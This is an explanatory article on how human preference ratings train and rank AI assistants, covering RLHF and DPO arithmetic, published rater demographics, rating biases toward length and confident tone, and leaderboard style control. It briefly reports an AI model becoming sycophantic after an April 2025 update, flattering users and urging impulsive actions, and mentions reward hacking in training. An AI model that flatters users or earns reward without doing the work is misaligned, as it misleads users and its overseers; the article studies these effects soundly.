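# How people rate chatbot answers for accuracy, helpfulness and cultural sensitivity, and how raters' backgrounds change the result

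## How ratings of answers train an assistant, and who does the rating

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. A model trained only on text from the internet can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers correct much of this by showing people answers and asking which are better. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. Each judgment is called a preference rating and can be a score for one answer or a choice between two or more.

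Developers use preference ratings to train models and to rank finished ones, and public leaderboards also rank models by them. Both the training and the rankings depend on who the raters are and what they reward. A rater's profile consists of their education, income, age, ethnicity, politics and country, where recorded.

### From a rating to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used an early version to turn the language model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model called InstructGPT, and published a detailed account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

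1. The company gathers prompts. OpenAI took most of them from customers who were trying out its models on a test page, and over 96% of the data was in English.
2. Raters write good answers to about 13,000 of these prompts, and the model trains on imitating them.
3. The model then produces between four and nine candidate answers to a prompt, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.
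4. A second model, the reward model, trains on those pairs. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer.
5. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the fifth step, the reward model scores the assistant's answers without any human looking at them. The 31,000 prompts used in this step had no human labels, so a model trained on a few dozen people's rankings took the place of human judgment for everything the assistant wrote during training. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the version it started from, because an assistant pushed too hard towards a high score can produce answers that only the reward model rates highly.

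The link between a score and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts wins and losses between pairs into one strength number for each competitor. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. Chess ratings use the same curve with a different unit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the conversion as about 174 Elo points per unit of reward.

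Training the reward model means choosing rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

loss = −log P(winner beats loser) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))]

If the reward model scores the answer the rater preferred two points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the rater's preference. OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from one ranking. The formula includes the prompt and both answers but not who the rater was, so when two people disagree about the same pair, the reward model can only learn a compromise between their judgements.

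### How the make-up of the pool can reverse the result

Some invented numbers show what that omission can do. Suppose graduates prefer answer X to answer Y 70% of the time, and non-graduates prefer X only 30% of the time. In a pool where graduates supply 80% of the ratings, X wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of comparisons.

In a pool where they supply 40%, X wins

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%.

The average loss is smallest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, p. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap then gives rX − rY = log(p / (1 − p)), which is +0.49 for the first pool and −0.16 for the second. The reward model trained on the second pool therefore scores Y above X, though no individual rater's taste has changed. In this example, the order flips when graduates' share of the ratings falls below half. A reward model trained on graduates alone would arrive at a gap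 of +0.85, and one trained on non-graduates alone at −0.85, so neither pool's gap matches that of either group.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the assistant's answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal end point of this training as the assistant's original probability of writing an answer, multiplied by exp(reward / β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model writes X and Y equally often and β is 1, the trained assistant would write X 62% of the time after training on the first pool and 46% after the second, matching each pool's split. With β at 0.1, the figures become 99% and 17%. OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT. A real training run may not reach the ideal end point, and its rewards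 come from many thousands of prompts, so these percentages are an upper bound on the effect rather than a forecast.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rests on the same end-point formula, read backwards. If the best assistant follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be worked out from the assistant: the reward of an answer equals β times the log of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that last term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

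loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(g_winner − g_loser)))]

where g is the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with no scoring model in between. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. As far as rater profiles go, the switch makes no difference. DPO fits the same pooled win rates, and the flipped example flips in just the same way.

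### Accuracy, helpfulness and cultural sensitivity as instructions

Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Under OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT, an answer was truthful if it contained accurate information and did not mislead the user. It was helpful if it followed the user's intention and helped with the task. Helpfulness included writing clearly, not rambling, and answering the question the user meant to ask. The third criterion, harmlessness, covered physical, psychological and social harm.

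OpenAI had no separate heading for cultural sensitivity, meaning how well an answer respects and fits the norms of the people it addresses or describes, but covered it under helpfulness and harmlessness. Under helpfulness, raters were to reward answers "sensitive to internationality", which should not assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the American one. Under harmlessness, they were to mark down answers that denigrated members of a group. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had raters check answers from its research assistant Sparrow against 23 short rules, one rule at a time. The rules included bans on stereotypes and on microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias against historically marginalised groups).

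Some of these criteria are easier than others to check against something besides the rater's opinion. Accuracy is the easiest. For tasks such as summarising a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether the answer contained information absent from the text. InstructGPT's answers did 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check some parts of helpfulness, such as whether an answer kept to a two-paragraph limit, but they mostly have to guess what another person wanted. OpenAI's raters had not written most of the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could read a prompt differently from the user. Cultural sensitivity also has a factual part, such as whether a country has a president, but careful people disagree about whether a remark demeans someone. Sparrow's raters showed low agreement on the microaggression rule.

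Raters may not check an answer's claims even when they could. Anthropic asked its raters to choose the more "helpful and honest" of two answers and mostly let them interpret those words themselves. The longer version of its instructions did tell them to verify specific claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods. But Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking in practice, and observed that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. In one case, the resulting reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of how American presidential elections work far above a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so neither resembled the machine-written text the reward model was trained on, which may explain part of the failure.

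DeepMind made Sparrow's answers easier for raters to check. Sparrow could search the web, and the interface showed the passage it had used beside its answer. Raters recorded whether each answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it before they chose the best one. They judged that the evidence supported Sparrow's answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Training then combined a preference reward, for the answer people liked best, with a rule reward averaged over the individual rules. The combined score could therefore balance an answer's appeal against any rules it broke, so raters did not have to.

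OpenAI had its raters weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against each other. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, on the grounds that these were what it really cared about. Raters could still favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law or lending. The raters in the final evaluation therefore applied a different standard from the one used for the training data. A finding that raters "prefer" inaccurate answers is hard to interpret without knowing which of these instructions they were given.

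### The published rater pools of 2022

The three projects above also published survey tables on their raters. Newer models have long since replaced the ones these projects trained, but the tables are still unusually specific about who rated the answers.

| Pool | Degree or higher | Postgraduate degree | Nationality or residence | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI), 19 respondents | 89% | 37% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | none published |
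| Anthropic, general workers, 115 respondents | 64% | 10% | US-based | none published |
| Anthropic, "select" workers, 28 respondents | 71% | 14% | about half from a US-based pool | none published |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | 100% | 34% | UK residents, native English speakers | 14 categories, largest 15% |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Since it could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. It also tested them on flagging such speech, ranking answers and writing their own, and looked for roughly 75% agreement on flagging and ranking. Only 19 of the contractors answered the voluntary survey, so the percentages in the table are based on very few people. Of the 19, 17 had a degree, and the two 22% shares correspond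 to about four people each. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts Filipino and Bangladeshi raters at half of OpenAI's workforce, but the survey figure is 44% of those who replied.

The make-up of one company's pool can also change quickly. OpenAI surveyed 21 of the raters who compared text summaries for it, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described them as more likely to be White and American. In the InstructGPT survey two years later, 53% identified as Southeast Asian and 32% as White.

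Anthropic recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and chose its regular workers by spot-checking how well they wrote. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. For a time, about 20 workers supplied some 80% of the data. This matters for the arithmetic above because the reward model is trained on each group's share of the comparisons, which can differ greatly from its share of the workers. In a related Anthropic project, workers tried to provoke harmful answers. There too, a minority did most of the work: about 50 of some 300 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In that group, 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the US Census figures the paper used for comparison.

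DeepMind required Sparrow's raters to have a degree. Two-thirds had stopped at the undergraduate level, 30% had a master's or similar, and 4% had a doctorate. DeepMind was the only one of the three laboratories to publish raters' incomes. Its table divides household income, in pounds, into fourteen categories, none of which holds more than 15% of the raters, so the pool had some economic variety even though everyone in it had a degree. The table gives only the share of raters in each category, not whether richer and poorer raters chose different answers.

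In the invented example, where graduates prefer X 70% of the time and everyone else 30%, X would win 70% of comparisons among Sparrow's raters, 66% among those who answered OpenAI's survey and 56% among Anthropic's red-teamers. In a pool matching the Census figure, it would win only 43%. The differences between these pools are real, but the gap in taste is made up, and real gaps may be far smaller or concern only some kinds of question. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its early dialogue model, lists as a limitation that its raters, who were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, may not fully reflect the user base.

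There is some evidence on the other side. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters who had not contributed to the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. This shows that the reward model had learned more than individual raters' quirks. It is weak evidence about backgrounds, though, because the new raters came through the same vendors and the five groups all came from one small, screened team. It is also easy to prefer a tuned model to raw GPT-3, so people of very different backgrounds could agree on that and still disagree about two competent answers to a question on religion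 or child-rearing. OpenAI described the procedure as fitting the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its raters and researchers.

Raters often disagreed even within these selected pools. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, and Sparrow's raters picked the same best answer out of three 67% of the time. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or arbitrary choices between equally good answers. Some may reflect stable differences between kinds of people, and a single reward model cannot separate the two. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the composition of the pool shapes the model for this reason, and that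 a homogeneous pool risks factual blind spots as well as ethical ones. Their argument draws on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, and needs measurements to support it.

### What human ratings do in 2026, and what laboratories disclose

Companies still use human preference ratings to build leading assistants. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Users also compare answers. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen with two responses for the user to choose between, and they presume, reasonably, that the choices are used to train a later reward model. These raters are whichever users choose to respond.

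Training now also uses signals other than human ratings. One is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater and compares answers according to written principles. In the original 2022 version, a model criticised and revised its own answers, then produced preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has published a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, which it calls a constitution, and the system card describes the later stages of training as aimed at behaviour that matches it. *Claude models explained*, an article from the data-labelling company Toloka, reports that Anthropic uses the principles to help generate synthetic conversations, responses and preference rankings. People still influence these judgments because they write the principles. If the judging model learned from human preferences, its judgments may also reflect the preferences of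 those earlier raters, though this is an inference and the size of any effect is unknown.

Another signal comes from tasks that a computer can score, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the known result. Anthropic's card reviews how the model behaved in its reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring success), including cases of reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the intended work. OpenAI, in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, credits part of that model's better alignment to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning". When a program does the grading, no rater's education or nationality directly affects the reward. Programs can grade a good part of accuracy in mathematics and code, but much less of helpfulness and hardly any of cultural sensitivity. Raters' backgrounds therefore probably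 matter most today for tone, advice and contested subjects, though no laboratory has published the breakdown that would confirm this.

The role of specialists in rating is less clear. Anthropic's card describes outside experts and evaluators who test versions of a model before release and whose findings inform the decision to launch, but this is a different job from ranking pairs of answers for training. Its paragraph on crowd workers does not separate people with professional expertise from general workers. It also omits the workers' number, education, income and country, although Anthropic published a full page of such figures in 2022.

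OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists publicly available data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text, totaling more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). These categories don't identify who produced the human-generated text. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed training data and methods as undisclosed for the previous generation of Claude.

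This reticence is common among developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers on how openly they report on their models. The average was 40 points out of 100, well below the previous year's. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose too little. The tables from 2022 remain the most detailed of these laboratories' accounts of their raters. Research on how a rater's background affects ratings therefore has to rely mostly on datasets that academics and independent groups have collected for the purpose.

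## Accuracy and helpfulness: what raters say they want and what they score highly

For PRISM, one of these datasets, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described in late 2023 what they wanted from an AI model, and most of them went on to rate answers from 21 models. Before seeing any answers, participants set sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that a model be helpful, factual, safe and so on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 of the participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

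Helpfulness averaged highest, at 89.6, just ahead of factuality at 88.7 and fluency at 86.8. Safety averaged 80.5, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged lowest, at 54.2. The factuality slider asked about responses that were "factual and informative", so participants who set it high may have wanted true answers, full answers, or both.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Simply comparing the scores of long and short answers would mislead, because some people score everything generously, some questions are easy, and a strong model may also happen to be a wordy one. PRISM offers a way round this. Each participant's opening message went to as many as four models, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared only the replies within such a set. In simplified form, their equation is

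score = conversation + model + screen position + (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight 12 × feature 12) + error

The conversation term accounts for whatever the replies in one set share, including the rater's generosity and the difficulty of the question. The model term accounts for each model's general quality. Each weight then gives the extra points associated with having more of one feature than the other replies in the set, when the other eleven features are equal.

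A program measured the twelve features in the text of each reply. Seven were proxies for qualities in the survey, such as similarity of meaning between reply and prompt as a proxy for helpfulness. The other five were not in the survey. Each weight below is for a difference of one standard deviation in that feature among replies to the same prompt.

| Feature of the reply | Survey quality it stood in for | Change in score |
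|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | fluency | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | values | +0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | diversity of views | +0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | factuality | −0.51 |
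| Positive sentiment | none | +0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | none | +0.09 |
| Variety of vocabulary | creativity | −0.07 |
| Warnings and caveats | safety | +0.05 |

Scores within a set typically spanned 52 points from best to worst, so the length effect is about a tenth of that range. The model that wrote the reply and the reply's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation within sets. Adding the seven survey-based features raised that to 22.6%, adding the five others instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The five features not covered by the survey therefore explained at least as much as the seven meant to capture people's stated priorities, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

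The −0.51 in the factuality row is not evidence that raters dislike facts. It is based on numbers and capitalised words, which are a crude sign of specific content, and nobody checked whether the claims in the replies were true. The length effect is also hard to interpret, because PRISM capped how much the models could write. The median reply was 57 words long and 12.9% of replies broke off in mid-sentence, so a longer reply may be one that got as far as answering the question. When participants later compared two replies from the same model, the length effect was still positive, but it was 1.84 points rather than 5.56.

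### Measures closer to what people perceive

Perhaps people misjudge their own priorities, or perhaps counting capitalised words fails to capture what they mean by "factual". Chen and colleagues tried to tell these apart by measuring each quality in three ways:

1. The text proxy is the single feature in the table above.
2. The lens composite is a weighted sum of all twelve features. Its weights come from how well each feature predicted participants' own later judgement that their chosen reply was, say, factual or helpful. The name comes from a theory in psychology, the lens model, in which people infer qualities they cannot see from cues they can.
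3. The aggregate profile ignores the text of the reply. It is the average of how factual or helpful other participants found that model's chosen replies.

The researchers fitted the second and third measures on one half of the participants and applied them to the other half. They then asked whether people who gave a quality a higher relative priority also rewarded it more:

weight on a quality = average weight + γ × the person's priority for it

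If priorities make no difference to scoring, γ is zero. Averaged over the seven qualities, it was 0.00 for the text proxies, 0.33 for the lens composites and 0.85 for the aggregate profiles. People who cared more about a quality favoured models that others saw as strong on it. Some of this effect remained after the researchers removed general quality (0.29), and it vanished when they paired each priority with the wrong quality (−0.06). The first check was needed because a model that seems good in one respect tends to seem good in all of them, which might have produced the effect by itself.

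The profile result is clear for helpfulness (γ = 1.50, standard error 0.39) but much less secure for factuality (γ = 0.71, standard error 0.34). The factuality figure concerns models that other raters *perceived* as factual. A reply's length was the strongest of the twelve predictors of how factual and informative people found it, while its density of numbers and names predicted almost nothing. Someone who puts accuracy first could therefore reward longer answers without noticing.

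People seem to know their own preferences better when the question is concrete. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments on earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later ones. Their priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict this.

In a medical survey that used a newer model, the qualities people called important also differed from those most closely linked to their satisfaction. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 American caregivers how much eight qualities mattered in a chatbot's answers about children's infections. Each caregiver then rated six answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a total of 1,146 ratings. Over 80% placed accuracy and credibility in the top two of five levels of importance, but usefulness had a stronger link to overall satisfaction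 than either. With the other seven qualities held fixed, one more point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53, compared with 2.15 for thoroughness, 1.81 for accuracy, 1.75 for readability and style, and 1.52 for credibility.

The uncertainty ranges for usefulness, thoroughness and accuracy overlap, so their order could change in a second sample. Still, readability counted about as much as accuracy, although caregivers had put readability among the least important qualities. "Accuracy" here means how correct an answer seemed to a parent. Huang and colleagues left out any quality that takes medical training to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines, so the survey cannot show whether the more satisfying answers were also more correct. Caregivers complained most often about excess length, in 120 of 415 negative comments, but 116 comments complained of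 too little detail. Those who wanted more detail often wanted something specific, such as when to take the child to a doctor.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers from five language models and counted the errors people noticed. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and a baseline version had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves.

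| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The error rate crowdworkers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, about a fifth for answers with no instruction, and about an eleventh for assertive ones. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

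The researchers checked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction (two others varied the complexity of the language), so each percentage in the last column is based on at most 60 answers. That is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they put "expert" in quotation marks when describing themselves. But the gap between their results and the crowd's is wide, and it also widened for assertive answers in a second type of error, misstating information from the request.

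The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for checking two answers against a list of error types, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. They seem to have relied on general impressions when they didn't check the facts. In one test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers answers that the same model had written for different requests. Workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

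The same pattern affects overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, and factual errors lowered them far less. Raters can't mark an answer down for an error they miss, so this doesn't show that they ignore errors they notice. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, though good answers may just sound more assertive. The models in this experiment are long obsolete, but the weakness was in the raters, and newer, more fluent models are no easier to judge.

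### What subject knowledge changes

In a later experiment, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated replies to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by a language model. Physicians had labelled the model's replies as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' replies from the model's. They rated the accurate AI replies as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Accuracy may therefore have had some influence on the ratings, but not enough for inaccurate AI replies to score below the doctors'.

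Lay people catch some bad advice. *But it sounded confident* varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of chatbot advice. Participants largely agreed with the accurate answers. They were strongly sceptical of inaccurate answers in some scenarios but agreed with them a good deal in others. Gender had no significant influence on trust. A rater's profile may therefore matter less than whether a lay person can spot the particular mistake.

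Summaries allow a stricter comparison because they can be checked against the source text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely crowdworkers' scores matched experts', using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. On factual consistency, alpha with the experts was −0.35 for crowdworkers and 0.65 for an AI judge, the open model Gemma 3. The crowdworkers' negative figure may partly come from using the scale differently, because alpha also falls when one group gives mostly high scores and the other spreads its scores out. Crowdworkers also gave a summary much the same score on all four criteria. On fluency, alpha with the experts was below zero for both the crowdworkers and the AI judges.

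Emotional support offers no facts of this kind to look up, but training still affects how consistently people judge it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), pairs of experts rated supportive answers on three qualities, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, and agreed with each other at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Lay raters agreed with each other at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, measured with a somewhat different statistic. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. Much of the lay disagreement was therefore noise that averaging removes, and a large pool of untrained raters can come closer to expert opinion than any one of them does. Averaging does not remove mistakes that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

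*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers rated replies to people who had shared a problem. In the conversations where crowdworkers disagreed over whether a reply dismissed or validated the person's feelings, no two experts disagreed in that way. The crowdworkers' opposing judgments of the same reply could both have entered a training set as valid preferences.

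Raters with different levels of expertise can agree on which answer is better but disagree about which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 chatbot answers and 70 physicians' answers to questions about medication. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%, and their agreement on which answers contained errors was only 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The expert also found errors in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, compared with 5.7% for the beginner. With only one person at each level, these differences may reflect how strict each rater was rather than how much they knew.

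Patients and clinicians also look for different things. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians checked whether it was correct and safe. The clinicians found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors, so lay raters in these studies who liked fuller answers were mostly not being misled. The risk depends on how often the model is wrong, which lay raters can't easily judge.

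*Search Arena* (2025) analysed the votes of ordinary users who compared answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's chances of winning a vote (coefficient 0.29). Irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Anthropic's workers also favoured answers with broken links.

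Researchers judged citations differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where scientists ask questions about the literature in their field and vote between two answers. These voters favoured citations that correctly supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the comparisons and found that more citations made an answer less likely to win, while a wider spread of sources made it slightly more likely. Knowledge of the subject may not account for the whole difference, because these scientists also asked the questions themselves and wanted to use the answers, whereas crowdworkers are paid to judge a stranger's prompt.

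### When user approval entered the reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

Companies can also collect ratings directly from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

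OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

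The checks before launch used the same kind of evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched because of the user results. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

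This is stronger evidence about training than a survey can give, because a deployed model changed, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that removed only the thumbs signal. It also suspected that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. In PRISM, phrases such as "great question" had almost no effect on scores. If users rewarded flattery in ChatGPT, they may have been responding to agreement with their own views and plans, which a count of stock compliments would miss.

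### Length on a public leaderboard, and style control

Length also matters in the votes behind public rankings. Scale AI runs a leaderboard called Showdown inside its chat application, which occasionally shows users two answers to the same message during a conversation, one from the current model and one from another model. Users can pick the left or right answer, "both good" or "both bad". According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

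Ties presumably account for the 13% or so missing from the two figures. If each tie counts as half a win, the longer answer takes about 73.5% of the points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gap in strength of log(0.735 / 0.265), or 1.02, which is about 177 points on the usual Elo scale. The thirteen entries on the leaderboard at its launch in September 2025 spanned only about 120 points. A gap of 2,000 tokens is large, well over a thousand words of English, and most comparisons will have involved smaller ones, but differences in length could still clearly reorder the models.

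Style control is the usual correction. It adds the visible differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models. On Showdown, d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences in length, formatting and loading time. The same votes determine the strengths and the weights g₁ to g₃ together. Suppose model A always writes 2,000 tokens more than model B and takes 73.5% of the points. The plain formula gives A an advantage of 1.02. If 2,000 extra tokens alone add an estimated 1.02 across all the votes, style control reduces A's advantage to zero.

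Length and formatting can affect rankings considerably. When Scale AI controlled for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting lifted OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Longer answers usually contain more, so style control can remove credit for useful content as well as for padding. Controlling for loading time has the same problem. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason for longer before they reply, which may improve the answer. With loading time controlled, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length fell from second to seventh. The votes alone cannot show how much of that drop came from removing a bias toward slow answers and how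 much came from removing credit for better ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.141 in the scientists' votes, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, a general public leaderboard, and 0.33 for Search Arena. This suggests that researchers are less drawn to long answers, but expertise is only one possible reason, because the platform also removed headings and bullet points and its questions were of a different kind. Hou and colleagues tried to separate length from content in the scientists' votes by measuring each answer's unique content, meaning how much of it the other answer did not cover. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win. After accounting for this, length made no significant difference (−1.2 points). These raters may largely have preferred additional material rather than length itself, though the measure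 does not assess whether that material was true.

A second, much smaller set gave the opposite result. In 169 comparisons by raters with or working towards a PhD, one standard deviation of extra length still added 21.4 points after the same adjustments. All these comparisons were between the same two models, so if one wrote longer answers and was also better in some other way, the analysis would attribute that advantage to length.

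In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that raters rewarded length more after long prompts and on controversial topics, so a single correction for length will be too strong for some questions and too weak for others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 preference data and found that length, refusals and similar features had weak effects individually but mattered in combination. A formula that simply adds up these features would miss their combined effect.

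Scale AI acknowledges that its formula may omit other influences on users' choices. Confident wording and agreement with the user could be two of them. Neither is among the three differences that Showdown measures, so a short, plain and quick answer can still gain votes by sounding sure of a false claim or by telling users they are right.

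## HUMAINE: model rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

Style control adjusts a ranking for how the answers look, but not for who votes. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE that takes the raters' backgrounds into account. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes its first round, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models.

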